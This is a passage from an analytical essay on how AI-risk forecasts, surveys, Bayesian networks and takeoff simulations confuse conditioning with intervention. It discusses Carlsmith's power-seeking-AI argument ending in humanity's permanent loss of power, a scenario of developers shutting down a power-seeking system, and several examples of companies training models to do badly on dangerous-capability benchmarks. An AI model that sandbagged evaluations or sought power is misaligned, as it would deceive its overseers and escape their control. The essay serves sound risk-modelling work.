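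A small model helps separate the effects. Suppose that AI is hard to control in 4,000 of 10,000 possible futures, and that a warning event happens in 3,200 of those 4,000 and in 500 of the other 6,000. Without a warning event, the extinction risk is 48% where AI is hard to control and 2.4% elsewhere. The response to an event cuts both risks by a quarter. These invented numbers reproduce the experts' averages: an overall risk of 16.8%, a 37% chance of the event, and a risk 1.9 times the overall risk if the event happens.

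| Futures | Number | Extinctions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to control, warning event | 3,200 | 1,152 | 36% |
| Hard to control, no warning event | 800 | 384 | 48% |
| Easier to control, warning event | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Easier to control, no warning event | 5,500 | 132 | 2.4% |
| **All with a warning event** | 3,700 | 1,161 | 31.4% |
| **All without one** | 6,300 | 516 | 8.2% |

If nobody responded to the warning event, the extinction risk in futures where it happens would be 41.8%, about five times the risk in futures without it. That factor of five reflects only the evidence the event provides. The response lowers the risk from 41.8% to 31.4%. With these numbers, the response would have to remove more than 80% of the risk to make extinction less likely in futures with a warning event than in futures without one.

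The lower risk that people expected after deadlier events could therefore mean that they expect a very strong response. It could also mean that they learn less from those events about how hard AI is to control, or that different people answered. The two conditional forecasts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Nobody would stage a disaster to provoke a response, so the effect of intervening on the event itself has little practical use. A government can, however, prepare its response. For that decision, it needs the probability of extinction in futures where the event happens, given one response or another:

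P(extinction | event, do(response))

This expression conditions on the event and intervenes on the response. Conditioning on the event is correct because a government wants its emergency plan to suit the kind of world in which the emergency would arise. In the model, the planned response lowers extinction risk by 10.4 percentage points in futures where the event occurs.

The expert who suggested the warning event included the condition that the "response is insufficient", but the final question left it out. Forecasters therefore had to average over good and bad responses. Their forecasts don't show how much the risk depends on the response, which governments can influence.

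For another question, forecasters assumed that AI systems had unintentionally killed more than a million people by 2050 and that a panel of experts judged the global response to have made no noticeable difference to the risk of similar events. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose 23-fold, though one strong opinion again had a large influence. There was no matching forecast for an effective response, so the increase doesn't show how much a better response would reduce the risk.

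### No aligned AGI by 2070

The experts' most informative question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. It would resolve "yes" if by 2070 no AI system both did well on tests of general ability and appeared to be aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intend. Signs of alignment would include good results on alignment tests and confidence among safety researchers. Six experts rated extinction 1.5 times as likely given a "yes" as overall, while the eight superforecasters rated it 0.8 times as likely on average.

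McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have no AGI of any kind than to have only unaligned AGI. This could explain the difference even if everybody agreed about how dangerous each kind of world would be. Suppose two forecasters put the extinction risk at zero without AGI, 40% with only unaligned AGI and 10% with aligned AGI:

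| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of no AGI | 16% | 28% |
| Chance of only unaligned AGI | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of aligned AGI | 54% | 66% |
| **Overall extinction risk** | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| **Risk given no aligned AGI** | 26.1% | 7.1% |
| **Ratio** | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The real superforecasters' risks were far lower, but dividing every risk by the same number would leave the ratio unchanged.

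The effect of preventing aligned AGI depends on how it is prevented, so it cannot be inferred from either forecaster's conditional risk alone. An effective worldwide ban on AGI would reduce the risk to zero for both. If companies instead abandoned alignment research and built AGI anyway, every future with aligned AGI would become one with unaligned AGI, and the risk would rise to 34% for the first forecaster and 29% for the second. Both policies result in no aligned AGI, so an analyst has to choose a policy before intervening on that condition in a model.

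The same problem affects the opposite outcome, aligned AGI. Suppose a government could guarantee aligned AGI in every future. That would reduce the first forecaster's risk from 17.4% to 10% but raise the second's from 9% to 10%, because many of the second forecaster's futures would otherwise have had no AGI. A government that could only make AGI safer where it would be built anyway would reduce the risk for both.

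Other questions in the study combined several conditions. The experts rated extinction 4.2 times as likely if, by 2070, spending on AI computing was high, researchers agreed that alignment was very difficult, and politicians gave safety too little attention. A government could tax computing or give safety more attention, but it can't decide how difficult alignment is. The factor of 4.2 doesn't show how much each condition contributes to the increase.

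The warning event has a related ambiguity because none of its thresholds requires an AI system to act against its owner's wishes. A government could meet one by using AI to run a blacklist, and preventing that would take different laws than stopping an AI system that its developers had lost control of.

### Worth watching but hard to use

A forecaster could learn a lot from some of these events even though changing them wouldn't help. For example, a panel of scientists might find that somebody could create an extinction-level pathogen at fairly low cost. The superforecasters rated extinction 1.9 times as likely given this finding, but a government couldn't reduce the danger by persuading the panel to give a different answer.

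Trying to change an indicator can even be harmful. Another question was whether AI developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million after it sought power, for example by hacking or acquiring resources. The experts rated extinction 1.4 times as likely if this happened. A company could prevent the event by leaving the system running, which would almost certainly be more dangerous than shutting it down.

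Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, is a less extreme case. The superforecasters rated extinction 2.5 times as likely if this revenue doubled every two years until 2030. A tax on AI products might reduce sales without affecting companies' most advanced research, which is probably what worries people most. Revenue may therefore be a good marker of risk even if reducing it would do little to lower the risk.

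A useful policy can also have no information value. If the regulator in the audit example sent auditors to hazardous labs somewhat less often, audited and unaudited labs could have the same incident rate. Knowing whether a lab had been audited would then not help predict an incident, even though audits would still halve the chance of one.

McCaslin and colleagues write that an intermediate event's policy relevance must be proportional to its likelihood and the strength of its link with the outcome. This standard is reasonable for choosing what to monitor. They suggest, for instance, that regulators who mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be giving those signals too much weight, which would be useful advice if larger surveys confirmed it. But a score based on this standard is a poor guide to what a regulator should try to change. The institute's plan for future projects makes that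 a separate task, in which forecasters predict how much different policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost.

The numbers are too uncertain to guide monitoring on their own. After the team corrected for multiple comparisons, no two questions had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount. The team found the experts largely among its own and its funders' contacts, and most were very worried about AI. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was higher in a later survey of seven of them, at 0.94%, mainly because one person had raised their estimate from 1% to 4.2%.

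### Conditional pairs

Metaculus (2023), a forecasting website, lets users ask questions of this kind. In a "conditional pair", forecasters estimate the probability of one event both if another happens and if it doesn't. In the site's introductory example, users gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below a market value of $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Once the market share was known, Metaculus would score only the forecast whose condition had been met. As with market prices, this rewards forecasters for reporting P(Y | X).

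Metaculus's advice on writing a good pair says that one event may follow from the other or a single factor may drive both, so neither event has to cause the other. Yet Metaculus also describes the pairs as a step towards helping people "quantify and understand the impact of particular events and policy decisions". A pair linked only by a common factor can't show the impact of one event on the other, and readers can't tell from the two percentages which kind of pair they are looking at.

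One of the site's own suggested questions is whether a US company would buy TikTok's American business before 2024 if the United States did not ban the app before then. This involves reverse causation, because a sale would remove much of the reason for a ban. Futures without a ban therefore include those in which a sale had already made one unnecessary. A forecaster should count these futures, but an official deciding whether to drop a proposed ban should not assume from them that a sale would become more likely, because dropping the ban might well remove the pressure to sell.

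The pairs are still useful in discussion. Metaculus points out that two people can agree about Bing's market share and Alphabet's value while having very different ideas of how they are related, and a pair can reveal such differences. The two people would also need to explain their reasoning, since they could agree on both percentages and still disagree about causes.

### The AI Pathways workshop

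In 2023, Metaculus applied conditional forecasts to AI policy at AI Pathways, a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Metaculus, about 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

Several questions concerned AI agents that might repeatedly improve the software around their own language model. One possible policy would restrict the model's API, the connection through which other programs use it, to stop agents from calling the model for this purpose. The median forecast for such self-improvement was 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them. The workshop report concludes that raising the chance of this policy is "potentially a high impact intervention" for anyone worried about self-improving agents.

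The gap may partly reflect other policies. Participants gave a 7% chance to API restrictions by 2027 and a 5% chance to both API restrictions and controls on releasing powerful models, which the workshop called export controls. So five out of every seven futures with API restrictions also had export controls. The median forecast for self-improvement was 60% with both policies in place. If the forecasts are consistent with one another, the forecast with API restrictions alone must be about 85%, since (5 × 60% + 2 × 85%) / 7 is 67%, the forecast across all futures with API restrictions. A government that could impose only API restrictions should then expect to lower the chance of self-improvement by about five points, even if every difference between these forecasts were causal.

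The 85% is only a rough estimate, because medians from a few people need not be consistent with each other. Still, it shows that an estimate conditional on one policy can include the effects of another policy that tends to accompany it.

Other influences could make the gap overstate or understate the effect of API restrictions. Countries whose governments restrict APIs might also have more cautious AI companies, and the gap would then include the effect of that caution. Governments might also restrict APIs only after agents had shown signs of dangerous self-improvement, as in the 62% pause forecast, which would make the restrictions look less useful than they are. Without causal assumptions, the worst-case calculation puts the probability of self-improvement under imposed API restrictions between 5% and 98%.

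Some participants probably thought causally. For example, when discussing limits on computing power, they reasoned that leading companies couldn't race ahead, which would leave more companies near the front. If others didn't think causally, the median mixes causal and conditional answers.

Workshop participants also gave US limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% if it didn't. They repeatedly explained that a catastrophe could win support for proposals that were politically unrealistic at the time, which is the response Aldred had in mind. But the workshop counted a disaster as a moderate catastrophe only if it prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The 30% therefore applied only to disasters that governments had already reacted to, and disasters that officials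 ignored would presumably do less to raise the chances of new laws.

### Safeguards against biological attacks

The institute's work on biological risk came closer to the question a policymaker needs to ask. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change with AI's abilities and with safeguards.

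The median expert gave 0.3% as a starting point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the study, experts then had to assume that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With a share of 50%, the median risk rose to 1.25%. They next said how their forecasts would change "depending on mitigation measures being in place". The measures were:

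- a requirement for companies to keep the weights of their most capable models private, along with protection against "jailbreaks", or tricks that get round a model's safety rules; and
- laws in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and similar products to screen their customers and orders.

With both in place, the median risk fell to 0.4%. The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

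This wording is still conditional, since the experts weren't told to imagine someone imposing the measures. But they assumed the same AI capability when comparing futures with and without safeguards, which removes the kind of confounding that made audits look harmful.

Smaller biases could remain. A government that requires screening may also run safer laboratories and detect outbreaks sooner, which would make screening look more effective than it is. It may also require screening because of a recent near miss, which would make screening look less effective than it is. Telling the experts to hold these factors fixed would remove both biases, although nobody could check whether they had done so.

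The 0.4% also applies to all the measures together. One government can require its own companies to keep their models' weights private, but it can't make every major economy screen orders for synthetic DNA. A minister deciding whether to act alone would need a separate forecast.

In another of the study's forecasts, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Governments had good reason to take that result as a warning. But if a company trained its model to do badly on the test and left its other abilities intact, the danger would change little.

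*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives an example in which the condition is the result of an experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. Before seeing the results, 77 forecasters gave median predictions that 12% of novices would complete the main tasks without language models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

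In a follow-up survey, the forecasters considered a possible repeat of the trial with newer models. If language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An ordinary conditional probability is appropriate here because nobody is proposing to set the trial's result. The trial measures the effect of giving novices access to AI, and its result is evidence about the wider risk. Forecasting the effect of withdrawing public access would require further estimates, such as the chance that determined attackers would find another model.

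### Asking for effects directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys use both kinds of question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It says comparing such scenarios lets it "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

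The word "partially" matters to anyone using these figures to judge a policy of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because current methods stop working, and the most dangerous systems might then never arrive. If a treaty slows progress instead, companies will still know how to build those systems and may do so when the treaty ends. The risk by 2100 could therefore be much higher with the treaty, even if AI had reached the same level in 2030. But delay might give governments time to prepare, which forecasters mentioned as one reason slower progress would be safer.

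Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separate scenarios from policies more clearly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how the US economy would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In another part of the survey, respondents predicted the "marginal effect" of six policies on economic growth and on labour-force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, both in the future they expected and in one with rapid AI progress. This has the same structure as the formula for responding to a warning event, with a condition on the world and an intervention on the policy.

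Their results for labour-force participation show why the distinction matters. Under rapid progress, experts expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Treating the whole seven-point fall as AI's effect would overstate that effect by about a factor of two. Asking experts directly for the effect avoids this mistake, but their answers are as hard to score as FutureSearch's grant forecasts.

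Regulators may soon face the same distinction. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck, who worked on that survey, has proposed that forecasts should trigger regulation before a dangerous ability shows up in testing or use. AI forecasters would have read-only access to companies' code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate probabilities such as P(biodisaster|deployment), the chance of a biological disaster if a company releases a model.

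Access to the company's test results is a good feature, for the same reason that Hanson wants insiders to trade in decision markets. A company normally releases a model only after its own tests look reassuring, but the release adds little information for a forecaster that already has the results.

The approval rule could bring the problem back. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if most forecasters consider it safe. A forecaster that assumes the release will happen could then infer that most others found little danger, and lower its own estimate. If they all did this, a dangerous model could be approved partly because each forecaster was relying on the others. To prevent this, the regulator could tell each forecaster to assume the release goes ahead regardless of what the others report.

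## Bayesian networks of AI risk

Surveys record how likely people think an outcome is, but usually not how they think the events leading to it are connected. Some researchers have tried to set out those connections in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that software can query. These networks look like the causal diagrams that epidemiologists use, and several of the researchers recommend them for comparing policies. Whether they are suitable for this depends on what the arrows stand for and what the software does when a user sets a variable.

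### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes one of the best-known numerical arguments about AI risk. It divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, given that all the earlier ones are true. The argument did not originally use a Bayesian network. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how power would help carry them out.

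| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
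| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is valid for any events in any order, whether or not one causes another. Starting with the catastrophe and working backwards, using the matching conditional probabilities, would give the same 5.1%. The product therefore can't show what would happen if somebody changed one of the premises.

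Alignment research that halved the 40% for the third premise would halve the product, to 2.6%, only if the later probabilities stayed the same. They might not, because they are averages over all the futures in which alignment is hard, and research would probably solve the easier cases first.

Suppose that the problem is moderate in half of those futures and severe in the other half, and that the last three premises all hold with probability 9.4% in the moderate cases and 40% in the severe ones. These two numbers are invented, but their average is 24.7%, the product of Carlsmith's last three figures. Research that solves every moderate case cuts the probability of the third premise from 40% to 20%, but it removes less than a fifth of the risk, leaving 0.52 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 4.2%. Research that solves only the severe cases also cuts the probability of the third premise to 20%, but the risk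 falls to 1%.

Blocking a premise completely would close this route to catastrophe, but the chain doesn't cover what would happen instead. For example, companies that couldn't build APS systems might invest in simpler AI that criminals can misuse. Total risk would fall by 5.1 percentage points minus whatever risk the replacement adds, and Carlsmith's six probabilities don't include that added risk.

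### Turning arguments into networks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) attempted to map the wider debates about catastrophic AI risk. In its 2022 summary report, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues set out the main hypotheses and disagreements and showed how they depend on one another. Martin, Chrisman and Englander then built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, which they presented in *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). Readers can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes.

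The interactive model runs in Analytica, a program somewhat like a spreadsheet that calculates each quantity from its inputs. Overwriting a quantity changes the quantities that depend on it but not its inputs, which is the correct way to model an intervention if the arrows are causal. However, a reader who lowers the probability of the third premise still has to decide whether the later probabilities should change too.

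Building such models by hand is slow. *AMTAIR* (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a 2025 thesis, describes a system that uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to extract them from texts. The language model first lists a text's variables and indents each cause beneath its effect. It is prompted to work out "what causes what" and to represent the author's view without improving it. The system then generates a question for every probability the network needs. Where the text gives no number, the language model estimates one from the wording, and a separate algorithm is meant to fill any remaining gaps with the least informative values.

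The thesis applies the system to Carlsmith's report and produces a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, so the six that Carlsmith gives can't fill all the network's probability tables. Many of the others presumably come from the language model's interpretation of words such as "likely".

AMTAIR's arrows are meant to be causal, but they represent what an author seems to believe about causes. If the author never mentions a confounder, the network will probably lack it. The extraction can also mistake a reason for a cause. It uses a notation called ArgDown, which normally marks that one claim supports another. Wet pavement supports the claim that it has rained, but a causal arrow from wet pavement to rain would point the wrong way.

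The thesis tests the system on a small network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. It rains on 20% of days. The sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days, which is how the system interpreted "usually don't run", and on 40% of dry days. Two of the overall probabilities appear to be swapped. The tables imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time and the grass is wet 45% of the time, but the thesis lists the reverse. The thesis calls the probabilities coherent because each distribution adds up to 1, but that check can't detect this mistake. The mistake does no harm if the software recalculates both figures from the tables.

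According to the thesis's *Conclusion*, AMTAIR can "trace intervention effects through complex causal networks", which is useful for evaluating policies. The thesis's example query on the small network is the probability of rain given wet grass, which is ordinary conditioning. AMTAIR uses pgmpy, a Python library that can either condition on evidence or intervene by cutting arrows, so anyone evaluating a policy needs to know which operation is running.

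A user can test whether software conditions or intervenes by setting the sprinkler to "off" in the sprinkler network and checking the probability of rain. If it rises from 20% to 29%, the software has treated the setting as evidence and will give a 24% chance of wet grass. If it stays at 20%, the software has cut the arrow from rain to sprinkler and will give a 17% chance. The same check works on a network of 23 variables.

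### An invented example: a test for dangerous models

Suppose that 20% of new AI models have a dangerous capability. A test flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of the rest. A model causes serious harm with probability 5% if it has the capability and 0.5% if it doesn't. For 10,000 models, this gives:

| Models | Number | Causing harm | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, flagged | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
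| Capability, not flagged | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| No capability, flagged | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| No capability, not flagged | 7,200 | 36 | 0.5% |
| **All flagged** | 2,600 | 94 | 3.6% |
| **All not flagged** | 7,400 | 46 | 0.6% |
| **All models** | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |

In the causal network, capability has one arrow to the test result and another to harm. When a user enters "not flagged", the probability of the capability falls from 20% to 2.7% and the probability of harm falls to 0.6%. The 0.6% figure is right for a customer who knows only that a model passed the test.

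Now suppose companies force every result to "not flagged", perhaps by training their models to fail the test's questions on purpose. None of the models becomes less capable, so 140 of them, or 1.4%, still cause harm.

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer for the capability. Conditioning on "no capability" gives a 0.5% chance of harm, and so does removing the capability from every model. The same is true of any variable that has no causes in a correct causal network, because intervening on it cuts no arrows. The two calculations also agree for the test result among models known to have the capability, as they did for audits at a lab that knew it was hazardous.

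An incorrect network can make conditioning and intervening give the same answer when they shouldn't. For example, someone might draw the arrow from test result to capability because an evaluator sees the result first and infers the capability from it. The tables would then show that the test flags 26% of models, and that 69% of flagged models and 2.7% of the others have the capability. This network reproduces every row above. But the test result now has no causes in the network, so the software would give 0.6% both for seeing "not flagged" and for forcing it.

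The mistake is more serious if people act on the test results. Suppose that companies must add safeguards to flagged models, and that these prevent 80% of the harm those models would cause. The overall rate of harm falls from 1.4% to 0.65%. Conditioning on "not flagged" still gives 0.6%, so passing the test seems to make little difference. But forcing every model to pass would remove all the safeguards and return the rate to 1.4%, more than double the rate with them.

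### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published networks for nine types of cyberattack, including phishing by amateurs and espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage for each type as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

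They divide each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, and assume that an attacker must complete every one.

The user sets an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and the software calculates a range for the expected yearly damage. It can also show how much each part of the formula contributes to an increase in damage. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage compared with attackers who had no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues say that the networks can't give, for example, the probability of success at one step given success at another.

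The benchmark scores have no parents in these networks, and arrows run from them to the attack steps. Murray and colleagues describe the arrows as "conditional dependencies". SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), says that the arrows show precedence or direct influence. But solving a benchmark puzzle doesn't help anyone break into a company. An AI system's hacking ability affects both its score and the attack's chance of success, and the score is a sign of that ability. SaferAI itself calls such scores indirect evidence and asks experts to infer a system's broader capabilities from the hardest task it can solve.

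The benchmark arrows therefore resemble the reversed arrow in the test example. SaferAI's software sets the scores as evidence, and cutting the arrows into the scores would make no difference because there are none. This method is fine for estimating how much damage to expect from attackers whose AI system has a given score. The estimate would mislead a company that trained its model to do badly on Cybench and then entered the lower score.

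The estimates are partly causal. The experts considered attackers with unrestricted access to an AI system, and the calculation compares them with attackers who got no real help from AI. The difference is an estimate of the effect of AI access when defenders don't adapt, since the risk models leave out new defences. It is not the effect of releasing one more AI model, because attackers who couldn't get that model would use another. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with the AI that attackers already have.

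SaferAI also suggests using the networks to find the steps where extra defences would help most. This has the same problem as Carlsmith's chain. A new barrier against break-ins will mostly stop the less skilled attackers, and those who still get in will probably do better than average at the later steps, so the barrier would reduce successful attacks by less than the multiplication suggests. But it could also deter people from attacking, which would make it more effective than the multiplication suggests. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers. A defender can still use the networks to find weak points, but needs other evidence on how attackers would respond.

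### Networks for setting risk thresholds

Many AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's abilities would require stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds often rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and treat risk as a yes-or-no matter. They propose a Bayesian network that would give the probability that a risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable". Their example network, for phishing (deceptive messages sent to steal passwords or money), links variables such as an AI system's command of language and a company's email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network is only an illustration, and a regulator couldn't use it yet.

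Jackson and colleagues describe three kinds of query. A user can set an outcome and see which causes become more likely, vary the probabilities of variables without parents, or enter "theoretical states" for any variable to explore "what-if" scenarios. They describe no separate query for interventions, although they say the graph shows causal relationships. They also want the graph to help answer which defensive measure would reduce risk the most, a question that requires an intervention.

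Working backwards from an outcome to its causes is a proper use of conditioning. Varying a variable that has no parents also gives the effect of changing it, provided the network is causally correct. The "what-if" scenarios are riskier because users can set variables that have parents. If companies buy strong email filters after criminals start targeting them, entering "strong filter" also raises the model's probability that the company is a target. The filter could then appear useless or harmful, as with the safety audits.

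Leaving targeting out of the network wouldn't help. The filter might then have no parents, so conditioning on it and intervening on it would give the same answer, but any probabilities taken from company records would still reflect who buys filters. Adding a command for intervening would be easy, since libraries such as pgmpy already have one, but finding out which common causes are missing would be harder.

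A threshold can work without any of this, at least at first, because a regulator who only wants to know whether danger has grown can use any reliable sign of it. But once a threshold can delay a product, companies have a reason to change the sign instead of the danger. In the test example without safeguards, if companies retrain half of the flagged models to pass without removing any capability, the unflagged group grows from 7,400 models to 8,700, and the number that cause harm rises from 46 to 93. The risk given "not flagged" is then 1.1%, so a regulator still using the old 0.6% would underestimate it by almost half.

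Jackson and colleagues also warn that companies that compare each new model only with earlier AI can make a steadily growing danger look acceptable. This seems right for a threshold on total risk, where comparing with a world without AI is more informative. But deciding whether to release a model still requires comparing it with what attackers could otherwise use. Readers should therefore check what "extra risk from AI" is measured against in each of these networks.

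### Elicited probabilities and the new rules

Regulators have started to ask for this kind of analysis without saying how to do it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods but doesn't define these. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The paper reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares SaferAI's approach with the threshold proposal. Its team includes contributors to both. According to the paper, there is no consensus on the best methods.

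The workshop paper suggests using different models for different decisions. Checking whether a system has crossed a threshold calls for a model that is clear near the boundary, while choosing between safeguards calls for one that gets the causal pathways right. This is close to the distinction between conditioning and intervening, but the paper's list of research priorities doesn't include separating the two in software or marking which arrows are causal. The paper also says Bayesian networks make causal structure explicit, which is true only if the builder intended every arrow to be causal.

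Most of the numbers in such networks will have to come from people's judgement. Few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and the workshop paper says experts struggle when they have no data to calibrate against. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated values for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks against small companies and could require 50 estimates from each person.

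For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues could compare these simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total damage, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less damage from an AI system that could solve a harder task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

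The workshop paper adds that using simulated experts may be circular, because they are the same kind of system as the ones whose risks they estimate. It also notes that dependence quickly becomes hard to handle as a model grows, since five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that their quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

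Nobody can check these models against a record of AI catastrophes, so the workshop's participants looked for partial checks. One is to change the inputs and see whether the ranking of the most important variables stays the same. That would reveal a fragile model but not necessarily a reversed arrow like the one in the test example. Another is to build several models and compare which safeguards work best in each. Jackson and colleagues consider matching results a good sign even if the models' estimates of the risk differ. Matching results are a much weaker sign if every model conditions on a safeguard instead of intervening on it. For example, all models built that way from the audit records would imply that audits increase incidents.

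Murray and colleagues' most useful suggestion for policy is to check individual steps against uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system helps people, as the laboratory trial with novices did. The result of a randomised study can go straight into one of the network's tables. But that result would cover only one step, and the heart-rhythm trial showed that a treatment can succeed at an intermediate step and still make the final outcome worse. They also point out that nobody can run a realistic study of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets, so estimates for those attacks will still depend on expert judgement.

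## Simulated AI futures sorted by how they end

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve also depend on judgement, which forecasters often build into a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as how quickly companies add computing power. A computer then draws a random value from each range, works out what would happen given those values, and repeats this many times. If AI automates coding by 2030 in 6,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 60%.

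To find out what follows from early automation, an analyst can intervene by changing an input and rerunning the program, or condition by keeping only the runs in which automation happened to come early. Conditioning needs no new runs, and it is sometimes hard to avoid. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median take-off of 3.6 years, measured from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive labour to AI that could automate all of it. This figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, since a run without AGI has no completed take-off to measure. AI research was probably easier than average in the remaining runs, so 3.6 years may be too short for a future in which AGI would not have arrived by 2100 without some extra push.

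### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The main milestones are:

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher |
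| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The first version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the "time horizon", the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Forecasters had to estimate how fast the horizon doubles, whether the doublings speed up, and how long the horizon must be for full automation. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

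A later update in 2026 added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were ten months, it would take 42 months. This comparison changes only the doubling time, so it shows the effect of slower improvement within the model.

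After coding, the speed of take-off depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Suppose computing power stays fixed and AI does all the research. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency, and let β measure how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Each doubling of research taste then takes b times as long as the one before, where

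b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. With the December version's median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But the inputs are uncertain, and in 38% of the runs the doublings became faster. In 17% of the runs, each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before (b < 0.7).

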